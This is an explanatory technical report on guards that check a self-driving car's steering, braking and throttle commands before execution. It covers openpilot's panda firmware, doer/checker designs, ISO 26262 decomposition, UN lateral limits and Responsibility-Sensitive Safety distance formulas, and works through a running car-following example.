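# Guards that check a self-driving vehicle's steering, braking and throttle commands before they are carried out

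## From the driving network's output to the wheels, and where a guard stands

A self-driving vehicle converts sensor measurements into steering, braking and throttle commands many times a second. In many current systems, a neural network does most of this conversion. Engineers train this driving network on recorded or simulated driving instead of writing out its rules, so they cannot tell from inspecting the network how it will behave in a new situation. Sometimes it will issue a command that would cause a crash. A guard is a separate component that checks each command, or the planned path behind it, just before the vehicle acts on it. The guard can let the command through, limit it or replace it. Researchers also call a guard a safety filter, a safety cage, a shield or runtime assurance.

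The proposed command is the one the network issues, and the executed command is the one the vehicle carries out. The guard intervenes when it makes the two differ.

Driving networks date back to the 1980s, and the early ones were tiny. Pomerleau (1989), in *ALVINN*, described one that steered a modified Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. It had 1,217 inputs (a coarse camera image, a coarser laser range image and one value for whether the road had looked lighter or darker than its surroundings), 29 hidden units and 46 outputs, with about 36,600 connections between them. Of the outputs, 45 stood for turns from sharp left to sharp right. After training on 1,200 simulated road images, the network drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, in sunny autumn weather. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous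 Driving*, trace later development from PilotNet, which in 2016 steered a car on real roads from camera images alone, to networks that also took a navigation instruction such as "turn left", and then to networks that detect other road users, predict their movements and plan a path within a single model. Engineers call a driving network end-to-end when they train it as a whole, from sensor input to driving output. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5 10B* (2026), a driving model that anyone can download, has 8.2 billion parameters in its main part and 2.3 billion more in the part that produces the path. Its successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 32 billion, according to Flaherty, in *Enhanced VLA model to support robotaxi development*.

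The argument for a guard starts from that growth. Pomerleau could print diagrams of individual hidden units and explain them. One, for example, responded to a road on the left side of the image and pushed the steering left. Nobody can do this for a network with ten billion parameters. Testing isn't enough either, because a car can meet endless different situations and the rare ones matter a great deal. A guard has a much narrower job. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, whose examples include a system that pulls fighter jets out of dives, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) argue that engineers can usually verify a guard more easily than the main controller, because it leaves out everything to do with performing the task well. Verifying the guard does not get harder as the network grows, and engineers don't have to repeat it each time the network changes. If the guard is a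 short program with a few inputs, a person can check it line by line.

The company comma.ai applies this division of labour to openpilot, its open-source driver-assistance software. Outsiders may publish modified versions, but according to the documentation page *Safety*, anyone who changes the safety code must keep the full set of safety tests and pass all of them. More generally, Hobbs and colleagues caution that a guard should add to engineers' confidence in a system, but that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller without it.

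### The path of one command

Openpilot is also a convenient example of the whole route from camera to wheels, because its code is public. A human driver has to stay attentive while it runs, but the steps would be much the same without one. An independent study, *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis*, describes these steps in order.

1. A camera delivers 20 frames a second. A vision network processes each frame, a second network turns the result into driving output, and a planner makes a plan from it.
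2. A control loop runs 100 times a second. In each round it reads the newest plan and the car's own measurements, and computes a steering value and an acceleration.
3. Another program translates those values into messages for the CAN bus (controller area network), the shared wiring over which a car's computers exchange data.
4. The messages pass through a separate circuit board, the panda, and from there to the units that operate the steering, brakes and engine.

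The panda already acts as a simple guard. According to comma.ai's blog post *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, it stores a variable that determines whether any control messages may go onto the bus. Switching on cruise control sets the variable, and pressing the brake pedal must clear it immediately.

Five rounds of control use the same camera frame, so some commands that reach the wheels are based on an image already 40 or 50 milliseconds old, not counting the networks' processing time. Other systems run at different rates. According to the independent guide *NVIDIA Alpamayo*, NVIDIA's model runs 10 times a second and takes 99 milliseconds from input to output on the vehicle. Notes on an October 2025 talk by Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, list cameras at 36 frames a second and motion data at 100 readings a second. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), a car travels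 20 centimetres in 10 milliseconds and two metres in 100 milliseconds.

The car also does not respond the instant a message arrives. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Planning*, built a simulated vehicle for training a driving network and had to include limits on how fast the steering, throttle and brake inputs can change, plus a lag before the engine and brakes take full effect. Earlier work had mostly left these out. They also matter for a guard, which will underestimate the car's stopping distance if it treats full braking as instant.

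### Pedal values or a path

Where a guard can go depends on what the driving network outputs. *Addressing the Waypoint-Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models* (2026) distinguishes action-based networks, which output low-level controls such as steering and acceleration, from waypoint-based networks, which output a series of future positions. According to the notes on Tesla's talk, its network is action-based, taking in billions of values and outputting the next steering and acceleration. Alpamayo produces a path of 64 waypoints covering 6.4 seconds, or 128 metres of road at 20 m/s.

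A conventional controller has to turn the path into steering and pedal values. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) describes one used for tests in the CARLA driving simulator. It multiplies the average distance between waypoints by ten to get a desired speed, and steers towards a waypoint about four metres ahead. It brakes if the desired speed falls below 0.4 m/s or if the car is going more than 10% faster than desired. It also caps the throttle at three quarters and cuts it entirely above 5 m/s, which is too slow for a motorway. So even without a guard, the vehicle may not do what the path implied. These limits are settings for tracking a path on a benchmark, and nobody offers them as a safety argument.

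For an action-based network, the guard sits between the network and the bus. It receives a steering value and a pedal value, which determine what the car will do for only the next few hundredths of a second. Guan and colleagues criticize direct commands because they are hard to constrain and because the same command can have different consequences depending on the state of the vehicle. The guard can use a model of the vehicle to predict where a command leads, but the prediction depends on assumptions about the commands that will follow.

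When the driving network outputs a path, a guard can be placed before or after the controller that follows it. Before the controller, the guard can compare several seconds of intended motion with the road edges, other vehicles and the planned route. Guan and colleagues cite this ease of checking as an advantage of paths, which have become the usual output in research. But a guard in that position can't check how well the controller will follow the path. A guard placed after the controller can also catch the controller's mistakes, but it doesn't have the intended path unless the design passes it along. Designers can also put guards in both positions. Hobbs and colleagues show a drone design with a guard at each of four layers, from the innermost control loop up to mission planning.

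### Monitor, fallback, intervention

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) reviews a wide range of guards from robotics and control theory and identifies the same three parts in all of them. The monitor checks whether a proposed command is acceptable, either by computing a danger score or by simulating what would happen next. The fallback is a way of driving meant only to avoid a crash, such as braking to a stop in the lane. The intervention scheme determines what the vehicle does when the monitor rejects a command.

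The monitor cannot simply ask whether the car is about to touch something. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour: it has not crashed, and no command can save it. What counts is whether the car is in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the fallback can still avoid a crash. Hsu and colleagues build this into their definition of a monitor. Slightly simplified, it reads

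$$\Delta(x,u) \ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; x \notin F \ \text{ and } \ f(x,u,d) \in \Omega \ \text{ for every } d \in D$$

where $x$ is the current situation, $u$ the proposed command and $\Delta$ the monitor's score. $F$ is the set of crashes and $\Omega$ the set of recoverable states. The function $f$ gives the next situation, which also depends on $d$: whatever the designer cannot predict, such as a gust of wind or the behaviour of another driver. $D$ is the range of such surprises that the designer has allowed for. In words, a command may pass only if the car will still be recoverable afterwards, whichever of those surprises occurs.

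If the car starts in a recoverable state, the simplest guard, which either passes a command or applies the fallback, is guaranteed to keep it in one. If the command passes the check, the next state is recoverable by the definition above. If it fails, the guard applies the fallback, which, from a recoverable state, avoids a crash and leads to another recoverable state. The same reasoning applies in every later round. The guarantee doesn't depend on what the network proposes, so it holds however bad the network is, but only as far as $D$ covers what really happens and $x$ describes the real scene.

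The fallback may never run. In the account of Hsu and colleagues, the guard only has to keep it available, and there are gentler things to do with a rejected command than slam on the brakes. A guard can

- pass the command unchanged;
- clip it to the nearest permitted value, so that a request for 8 degrees of steering under a 5-degree limit goes out as 5;
- replace it with a newly computed command, perhaps one as close as possible to the original;
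- hand control to another controller, for a moment or until some condition for giving it back holds.

Most research has focused on monitors and fallbacks. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) notes that the intervention scheme has received relatively little attention and that most existing guards still use either-or logic.

### Two ways to be wrong

A false intervention is one against a harmless command, and a missed intervention is a harmful command that the guard lets through. Hobbs and colleagues use the statistical terms false alarm and missed detection. Under the definition above, a passing score implies safety, but a failing score does not imply danger. A monitor can therefore meet the definition and still reject many harmless commands. A guard that never let the car leave its parking space, for instance, would have no missed interventions but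 would reject every harmless command to drive away.

Making a given monitor stricter generally reduces missed interventions but increases false ones, so the right strictness depends on how much harm each error does. Hobbs and colleagues compare this with lift doors, where failing to detect a person is serious but reopening for no reason does little harm, since people can take the stairs. A car in moving traffic has no such harmless alternative. The errors are also hard to count on the road, because after an intervention nobody observes what the proposed command would have led to. Engineers have to estimate it, usually by simulation.

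### A car closing on a slower one

We can compare the approaches using one example. A self-driving car is travelling at 20 m/s, 45 metres behind a car in the same lane that is travelling at 10 m/s. The driving network issues a command to accelerate at 1 m/s².

At constant speeds the gap would close in 4.5 seconds. The command is mild, and on an empty road it would be harmless. Whether a guard should intervene now, and what it should send to the wheels if it does, also depends on how hard each car can brake, whether the driver ahead might brake suddenly, how long the guard and the brakes take to respond, and whether the measured 45 metres is right. The approaches treat these unknowns differently, and this report will apply each approach to this same case.

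There are five competing approaches to designing a guard. The simplest sets fixed limits on steering, braking and throttle, regardless of the scene. Another applies traffic-safety rules that depend on the scene, such as a minimum following distance. A third switches to a trusted backup controller when the network's command looks dangerous, while a fourth makes the smallest correction that leaves the car able to recover. The fifth trains the guard itself from data. Others reject all five, arguing that the driving network should be trained to drive safely and that a separate guard is unnecessary. The disagreements are mostly about three questions: whether a guard detects what the network missed, when an intervention itself causes harm, and whether a guarantee proved in theory holds on real roads.

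## The case for fixed limits on steering, braking and throttle

The simplest kind of guard compares the proposed command, and perhaps the car's own speed, with numbers an engineer chose in advance. It uses no information about the road. One number caps how strong a command may be and another caps how fast it may change. Suppose the steering limit is 300 units of torque, with a rise of at most 3 units per message, at 100 messages a second. If the driving network suddenly outputs a command for full torque to the left, the torque takes a whole second to build up to that level, whatever caused the command.

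Supporters of fixed limits consider it an advantage that the guard has no camera, because low sun or heavy rain can't cause it to misread the road. A guard that uses a camera needs software to interpret the image, and that software can make the same kinds of mistake as the driving network.

The guard does usually need to know the car's speed. A car going round a curve of radius $R$ at speed $v$ has a sideways, or lateral, acceleration of

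$$a = \frac{v^2}{R}$$

With a limit of 3 m/s² on sideways acceleration, the tightest permitted curve has a radius of 33 metres at 10 m/s and 133 metres at 20 m/s. In a car with 2.7 metres between its axles, that means turning the front wheels by about 4.6 degrees at the lower speed and 1.2 degrees at the higher one. A single cap on the steering angle would therefore be far too loose for a motorway or far too tight for a car park.

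### A simple checker for a complex doer

The strongest argument for such a guard is called doer/checker. The doer drives the car, and the checker can only stop what the doer proposes. If engineers build the checker to a high standard, they don't have to build the doer to the same one. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University is one of the best-known advocates of this idea for self-driving cars. Koopman, Wagner and colleagues patented a vehicle design with the university in *Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021).

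For anyone to get hurt, the doer has to propose a dangerous command and the checker has to let it through. Suppose the doer is a network that commands a violent swerve once in 1,000 hours, and the checker misses one in 100,000 of these commands. A violent swerve then reaches the wheels once in 100 million hours. Nobody could show a rate that low by test-driving the network, but engineers might be able to show it for a few hundred lines of checking code.

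Multiplying the two failure probabilities works only if the failures are independent. A shared sensor, a shared power supply or a misunderstanding common to the programmers could make both fail at once. Fixed limits help keep the failures independent because they have so little in common with a neural network.

A simple checker will also block some harmless commands. Letting the doer override the checker whenever it reports high confidence would defeat the checker's purpose, because a faulty doer can report high confidence too. Designers can either accept the blocked commands or make the checker more sophisticated, but then they have to build the extra parts to the same high standard as the rest.

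*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) uses "separation" for the advantage mentioned earlier, that engineers can change the network without verifying the guard again. It also reports that nobody had stated precisely when separation holds, and that one widely used way of certifying such systems violates the conditions for it. Separation is easier to achieve with a fixed limit than with most guards, because a guarantee such as "no request above 2 m/s² reaches the engine" concerns only the command and so can hold for any network on any road. However, this is a much weaker guarantee than "the car will not crash".

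### Splitting a requirement under ISO 26262

The car industry's standard for functional safety, ISO 26262, has a procedure that fits this argument. Functional safety is about harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers list the ways a system could malfunction and, as nvdungx explains in *EGAS Architecture Concept*, rate each resulting hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily people could control it. The ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. Below A is QM (quality management), which means ordinary good practice is enough. Electric power steering needs ASIL D because its motor can overpower the driver.

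Developing a large neural network to ASIL D would be extremely hard. The standard offers a way round the problem called ASIL decomposition. According to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), engineers break a safety requirement into redundant requirements, each able to achieve the safety goal independently, and can then give the parts lower ratings. No Magic, which makes engineering software, lists the permitted splits:

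| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | C + A, B + B, or D + QM |
| C | B + A, or C + QM |

If QM counts as 0, A as 1 and so on up to 4 for D, the levels of the parts always add up to the original level. The relevant split for doer/checker is D + QM. For example, if the car must never swerve too fast for the driver to correct it, the guard carries that requirement at level D and the driving network can stay at QM.

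The network gets its lower rating only if the two parts are independent enough. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* notes that otherwise both keep the original level. *ASIL Decomposition* (2013), which draws on its authors' work developing the standard, reports that some companies apply decomposition in ways that don't fit the standard's intent. Decomposition deals with systematic failures, such as design mistakes and software bugs. It does not lower the requirements that protect against random hardware failures, such as a chip wearing out.

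A bigger limitation for self-driving cars is that, according to ISO's summary, the part on decomposition does not address "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. A driving network can misjudge a gap even when its hardware and code work as designed. A D + QM split is therefore good evidence that a swerve limit will hold, but not that the car will keep its distance.

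### The electronic throttle

Carmakers had put a checker on a computer's commands long before they had driving networks. In older cars a cable ran from the accelerator pedal to the engine. When manufacturers replaced the cable with sensors and a computer, a software bug could in principle make the car accelerate on its own. A group of German manufacturers agreed on a common answer, the E-Gas monitoring concept. It has three levels:

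1. The functional level runs the engine: it reads the pedal and sets the throttle.
2. The function monitoring level checks the inputs and outputs of the functional level, and reacts if the engine is doing more than it should.
3. The controller monitoring level checks the processor itself. A separate chip keeps sending it questions, and shuts off the outputs if the answers are wrong.

*E-gas Monitoring Concept* (2019) explains that engineers develop the first two levels independently so that the same design mistake does not affect both in the same way. Monitoring has to stay simple. In every driving cycle, the system tests whether it can still shut off the output, because a failed shut-off could otherwise go unnoticed. The guidelines that nvdungx lists also call for graded reactions, in which a fault counts as "assumed" until the system confirms it, and the system may stop the engine only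 when no other reaction would leave the car controllable.

*Efficient Application of Multi-Core Processors Within the 3-Level Monitoring Concept* (Großmann, Hirz and Fabian, 2016) reports that manufacturers have used the 3-level monitoring concept for drive-by-wire systems since the 1990s and have extended it to other parts of the car. Simple checkers have therefore been used in mass production for a long time, but their adoption doesn't show how many accidents they prevented.

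An engine monitor is only partly comparable to a guard on a driving network. The monitor can check the engine's output against the pedal, which shows what the driver wants. If the driver's foot is off the pedal and the engine is pulling hard, something is wrong. When a network drives, the request itself may be wrong, and the guard has no independent indication of what it should have been, so it can only check whether the request is within bounds.

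The engine computer will not catch a bad torque request either. Under the E-Gas guidelines, the computer that sends the request is responsible for its content, while the engine computer checks that the message arrived intact and up to date. A request to accelerate into the car ahead would pass if it met those conditions.

### What openpilot's safety firmware enforces

Comma.ai's openpilot has a guard of this kind on the panda, the circuit board between the driving computer and the car. The panda has its own microcontroller, and its safety code does not use the camera. According to *Safety*, the company designed the system around two requirements. The driver must always be able to take back control immediately by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button, and the car must not change its path so quickly that the driver cannot react safely.

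The panda meets the first requirement by clearing the variable described earlier when the driver presses the brake. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* describes a standard version in which pressing the accelerator also clears the variable. After powering up, the panda sends nothing to the car until someone selects a safety mode, according to *opendbc*, the documentation of the repository that holds the safety code.

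Meeting the second requirement takes specific limits, which depend on the car. Some steering units take a requested torque and others a requested angle, and some respond more strongly than others. Comma.ai sends only the kinds of message that the manufacturer designed for its own lane-keeping and cruise-control functions, so the car's built-in limits still apply. The panda adds its own limits, which the company wrote after injecting test messages to see what cars would do.

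When a message breaks a limit, the panda blocks it without working out a better command or taking over the driving. Comma.ai can rely on blocking alone because a human is supposed to be watching. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* says that with such a system, "doing nothing is always a safe option". In the terms of the previous section, the driver is the fallback, so a state is recoverable if an attentive person can still rescue the car from it. The limits are meant to keep the car in such states.

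*Safety* bases the limits on two international standards, ISO 11270 for lane-keeping assistance and ISO 15622 for adaptive cruise control. Under the sideways limits, it estimates that maximum steering would take 0.9 seconds to move the car one metre off its path. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 85 centimetres to spare on each side, so in the worst permitted case it would start to cross the line in just under a second. A driver with both hands on the wheel would feel the pull almost immediately and might well correct it in time, but one looking at a phone probably would not. This is why comma.ai treats its driver-monitoring camera as part of the safety design.

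The code is small enough to test hard. *opendbc* describes the checks that run automatically on changes to it:

- An analysis program searches the code for likely mistakes and for violations of MISRA C:2012, a set of rules for writing safer programs in the C language.
- The compiler treats every warning as an error.
- Unit tests check the safety logic separately for each supported car variant, and together they have to run every line of it.
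- A mutation test checks the checker, by seeing whether the search for MISRA violations picks up faults that someone has put in on purpose.

Comma.ai also tests every current version of the board itself, according to the panda documentation indexed by Ecosyste.ms. These tests include further checks of the safety logic and of how messages pass through the board.

This testing is about as thorough as anyone could ask of a small open-source program, and nobody could test the driving network as thoroughly. Still, running every line doesn't test every combination of inputs, and the tests can only show that the panda enforces its limits, not that the limits are tight enough. The panda also isn't ASIL D hardware, so it could not meet the ASIL D requirements in a D + QM split alone, and the car's own steering unit has to meet them.

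Fixed limits give comma.ai the separation that a doer/checker design is meant to provide. The company says that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network, and it invites outsiders to experiment with the driving models as long as they do not change the panda code or the driver monitoring.

### The limits in UN regulations

Regulators have set similar limits. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer and control speed together while the driver remains responsible. It requires that the driver can always control what the system does, allowing for reaction time, and lists limiting the steering output as one way to ensure this. The manufacturer must specify the maximum lateral acceleration at which the system will keep its lane, which may not exceed 3 m/s² for cars and vans, or 2.5 m/s² for buses and heavier lorries.

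A further rule limits lateral jerk, the rate at which lateral acceleration changes, to 5 m/s³ averaged over any half second, so lateral acceleration can rise by at most 2.5 m/s² in that time. Under both rules, and assuming the steering responds instantly, a car needs at least about 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways, which matches comma.ai's figure.

The 01 series of amendments, in force since September 2025, keeps these limits but adds some tolerance. In the text published in BOE, Spain's official gazette, a system may exceed the manufacturer's specified value by up to 0.3 m/s², to no more than 3 m/s² for a car. For up to two seconds, it may exceed the specified value by up to 40%, to an absolute maximum of 3.3 m/s². A car with a specified value of 2 m/s² may therefore reach 2.3 m/s² with no time limit and 2.8 m/s² for up to two seconds.

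The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 79* (2019) covers steering equipment and limits lateral acceleration for automatic steering. Manufacturers have found such limits too tight. The electric-vehicle association AVERE proposed in *UN R79* (2019) to raise the maximum for cars to 4 m/s² at speeds up to 80 km/h, but only without heavy rain and at temperatures above 4°C. Tesla has also asked to exceed the lateral limit. AVERE's conditions point to a weakness of fixed limits, which are stricter than necessary on a dry road in summer because they also have to suit a wet one in winter.

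It is hard to say how well the UN limits work. When a working party discussed a draft 02 series in January 2026, China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). The chair of the task force replied that each new series adds uses for the systems and is not meant to fix safety deficiencies. The working party then forwarded the draft for a vote in June. The late edits that GlobalAutoRegs lists do not change the lateral limit.

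Regulation 171 sets no numerical limit on acceleration or braking. Both must remain "manageable" for the driver and the surrounding traffic, and the system may brake harder when safety requires it. A fixed braking limit would be awkward because a guard with no information about the road can't distinguish an emergency stop for a child from a mistaken one for a shadow. A limit low enough to soften the mistaken stop would also weaken the necessary one.

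### The slower car ahead

Suppose the guard in the car-following case caps acceleration at 2 m/s². The self-driving car is travelling at 20 m/s, the car 45 metres ahead is travelling at 10 m/s, and the network outputs a command to accelerate at 1 m/s². The guard allows the command because it is below the cap. It would also allow the command if the gap were five metres, because the gap is not one of its inputs.

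The cap does somewhat slow the approach to a crash. The table shows what happens if the car ahead keeps its speed and the network keeps commanding the same acceleration. The third column gives the last moment at which braking at 8 m/s², close to a car's maximum on a dry road, would still avoid a crash if the brakes worked instantly.

| Acceleration | Crash if nobody brakes | Last moment to brake | Closing speed at impact |
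|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s² | 4.5 s | 3.9 s | 10.0 m/s |
| 1 m/s² (proposed) | 3.8 s | 3.0 s | 13.8 m/s |
| 2 m/s² (the cap) | 3.4 s | 2.5 s | 16.7 m/s |
| 4 m/s² (blocked) | 2.9 s | 1.9 s | 21.4 m/s |

The guard would give the driver an extra 0.6 seconds by blocking a request for 4 m/s² and holding the car to 2 m/s², but it has no effect on the command that the network actually issued.

Defenders of fixed limits would reply that the guard is meant to keep anything from happening too suddenly for someone else to correct, not to prevent this crash. In the example, an attentive driver has three seconds to notice the car ahead and brake. The car may also have automatic emergency braking, which United Nations Regulation 171 requires in any car approved under it. The driving system may not switch that braking off or suppress it while it is active. Under the regulation, a collision is imminent once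 braking at less than 5 m/s² can no longer avoid it. In the example, that point comes after 2.6 seconds, 1.2 seconds before impact.

That is a good answer for a car with a driver, but safety then depends on the driver or the emergency brake, and the fixed limits only give them time to act. In a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel, blocking a command and doing nothing else is no longer safe, and the three seconds help only if another component uses them. That component has to detect the car ahead and measure its distance and speed. With those measurements, the guard can also adjust its limits to the situation, blocking an acceleration of 1 m/s² behind a slow car while allowing it on an empty road.

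## The case for traffic-safety rules that depend on the scene

A guard that receives the distance and speed of the car ahead can apply the kind of rule that driving instructors teach, such as keeping a safe distance, stopping at red lights and giving way to people on a crossing. Engineers turn each rule into a formula that uses measurements of the scene to set a limit on throttle, brake or steering, so the limit changes as the scene does.

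Supporters of this approach want every intervention to be traceable to a rule. When the guard brakes, a log can record which rule applied, the distance and speed used, and the resulting limit. After a crash, an investigator can redo the calculation by hand. Regulators can also object to a rule without waiting for a crash. The rules also cover misjudged gaps in traffic, which ISO 26262 leaves out, because a car that follows too closely breaks a rule even when nothing in it has malfunctioned.

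### Deriving a safe following distance

The best-known rule of this kind comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of careful driving from Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue against relying on test drives. They put the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers at one per million hours and want self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. At 30 miles an hour, showing this would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to start again whenever they changed the planning software. Their alternative is to define careful driving in formulas and prove that a car following them does not cause crashes.

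The simplest case has two cars in one lane. In the worst case, the car ahead suddenly brakes hard. The car behind takes a moment to respond and may even be accelerating during that moment, and only then does it brake. The distance between them is safe if both cars can come to a stop this way without touching. Let $v$ be the speed of the car behind and $v_a$ the speed of the car ahead. The calculation needs four assumptions:

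- $\rho$, the response time of the car behind;
- $a$, the most it will accelerate during that time;
- $b$, the least it will brake afterwards;
- $B$, the hardest the car ahead will brake.

During the response time, the car behind travels at most $v\rho + \frac{1}{2}a\rho^2$. The first term is the distance it would cover at its original speed, and the second is the extra distance from accelerating.

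Its speed is now $v + a\rho$. A car braking steadily at $b$ from speed $w$ stops in $w/b$ seconds and averages half its original speed, so it travels $w^2/2b$. The braking distance is therefore $(v + a\rho)^2/2b$.

The car ahead also keeps moving while it brakes, and travels $v_a^2/2B$ before it stops. The car behind can use that stretch of road too, so this term comes off the total:

$$d_{\min} = v\rho + \frac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_a^2}{2B}$$

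If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. Comparing the two stopping points is enough when $b$ is smaller than $B$, as the proof assumes, because the gap is then narrowest either at the start or once both cars have stopped. If the rear car brakes harder than the front car, the gap can be narrowest while both are still moving, and the formula can give too short a distance.

*Minimum safe distance* (Braun, 2018) explains that the first published version of the safe-distance rule made the distance too long by $\frac{1}{2}a\rho^2$, because it treated the car behind as travelling at its highest speed for the whole response time. Thusitha Parakrama of Mobis Parts Europe had pointed out the mistake on LinkedIn. It was small and on the safe side, and it was easy to find because the rule fits on one line.

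Take the car-following case, with speeds of 20 and 10 m/s and a gap of 45 metres. Suppose the response time is 0.5 seconds, the car may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during it and brakes at 6 m/s² afterwards, and the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The four terms are

$$10 + 0.25 + 36.75 - 6.25 = 40.75 \text{ metres}$$

The gap is longer than that, so the guard passes the command. The formula already allows for more acceleration than the 1 m/s² in the network's command.

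If the network keeps accelerating and the car ahead keeps its speed, the gap becomes too short after 0.3 seconds and the command no longer passes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this a dangerous situation and define a "proper response" to it: the car may use up its response time, but must then brake at $b$ or harder until the distance is safe again. Here that means braking at 6 m/s² for about half a second, down to roughly 17.7 m/s, which passengers would certainly notice. The rule guarantees room to stop, but a designer who also wants a smooth ride has to make the guard ease off the throttle earlier.

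The proof that this prevents rear-end crashes uses the earlier step-by-step argument for recoverable states, with a safe distance as the recoverable state and braking at $b$ as the fallback. At the moment the distance becomes unsafe, the car behind has, by definition, just enough room to respond and stop. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) repeated the proof in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, and translated the proven model into Python code for simulation tests.

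### Junctions, pedestrians and responsibility

Cars also change lanes and cross each other's paths, so RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance. It assumes that both cars may drift towards each other during the response time and must then stop drifting. A situation counts as dangerous only if the cars are too close both along the road and across it. Otherwise, two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes would always count as being in danger. The distance that became unsafe last determines the response. A car that gets too close behind another must brake, and one that drifts too close to its neighbour must stop moving sideways.

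Right of way changes who has to respond. A green light gives a car priority, but the car must still brake if another car is stuck in the junction and there is room to stop. Pedestrians have their own values for response time, acceleration and braking. Someone standing in a residential street could set off in any direction, and with a response time of half a second and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², they would cover 50 centimetres before stopping again. An approaching car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around them. At a crossing where the pedestrian has a red light, the car may assume that they will wait. If they step out anyway, the car must stop if it still can, but it is not responsible under RSS if they stepped out too late for it to stop.

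A car surrounded by others on a motorway can't prevent all of them from hitting it, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues promise only that a car following their rules will not cause a crash. This focus on responsibility gives the model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), its name. If everyone followed the rules, there would be no crashes. RSS also requires a car to avoid a crash that someone else is about to cause, if it can do so without causing another. Under this rule, according to Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety*, a car may swerve across a lane line to avoid an object that suddenly appears.

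A guard can apply RSS to each nearby road user separately and then keep to the strictest limit. The computation grows in proportion to the number of road users, and the limits never contradict each other. The designers left out some precautions to achieve this. For instance, RSS doesn't require a car to speed up a little when another approaches fast from behind, because that could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front.

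### Who chooses the numbers

The formula is only as good as its four assumptions. In the car-following case, changing any one of them can reverse the decision:

| Assumption changed | Required gap | Command at 45 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.75 m | passes |
| Own car brakes at 8 m/s² | 31.6 m | passes |
| Own car brakes at 4 m/s² | 59.1 m | blocked |
| Response takes 1 s | 55.1 m | blocked |
| Car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² | 42.0 m | passes |
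| Car ahead can stop instantly | 47.0 m | blocked |

The braking rate assumed for the self-driving car itself matters most here. A manufacturer that assumes 8 m/s² can let its cars follow more closely, but they must brake that hard when the gap becomes too short. At 4 m/s², the cars leave a longer gap and brake more gently, but other drivers will often move into the space.

Using the most cautious value everywhere is not a solution, because it can slow a car drastically. In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues tested a trained driving program on a simulated single-lane road, with and without a guard that enforced the RSS distance. In 100 seconds, the program covered an average of 0.97 km without the guard and 0.89 km with it. A stricter guard, which always required the gap needed if the car were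 at top speed and the one ahead were standing still, reduced the average to 0.08 km. There were no crashes in any of the three conditions, so the extra caution brought no measurable benefit.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the values, because these values determine what one driver may assume about another. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) argues that where RSS draws the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. In IEEE SA's *Driving Responsible Advancement of Automated Vehicles*, Jack Weast, a Mobileye vice president, compares the values to speed limits, which also represent a level of risk that the authorities have accepted on everyone's behalf.

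Weast chaired the group that tried to turn this idea into an international standard, IEEE 2846. The IEEE is a professional association of engineers that publishes technical standards. TelecomTV's *IEEE to define a formal model for safe automated vehicle decision-making* announced the original plan, which was to develop a mathematical model of driving decisions, with RSS as the starting point, and a method and tools for testing whether a vehicle conformed. About 30 organisations, including Waymo, Zoox, Ford and Nvidia, took part with one vote each, according to Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars*.

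The standard published in April 2022 is more modest. It keeps the RSS idea that a safety model must include explicit assumptions about other road users, expressed as limits on physical quantities such as braking, acceleration and response time, but it does not prescribe the RSS formula. For each of a set of common situations, it lists the quantities that need an assumed limit. For following another car, the overview by IEEE (2022) shows only one, the hardest braking by the road user ahead, and gives it as a symbol without a number. According to IEEE's *WG* page, which describes the working group's projects, errors in perception are out of scope and the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A companion document from 2024, IEEE 3321, gives guidance on finding suitable values.

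The limits are supposed to cover what is "reasonably foreseeable", which the standard defines as technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. That definition allows a wide range of limits. The group's review of earlier research found an average speed of 1.5 m/s for people walking over a crossing and a maximum of 12.4 m/s for someone running into a junction. A car that allowed for the higher speed everywhere would have to drive very slowly through every town. IEEE's overview found only two relevant figures in existing rules. Germany lets a self-driving car assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s², and a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping treats braking by the system at more than 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

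It would make sense for a public authority to set the assumptions about other people, because these affect everyone on the road and a manufacturer has a commercial reason to choose ones that let its cars drive faster. The manufacturer is in the best position to measure how hard a particular car can brake, but someone else should check the result, and the value has to fall when the road is slippery.

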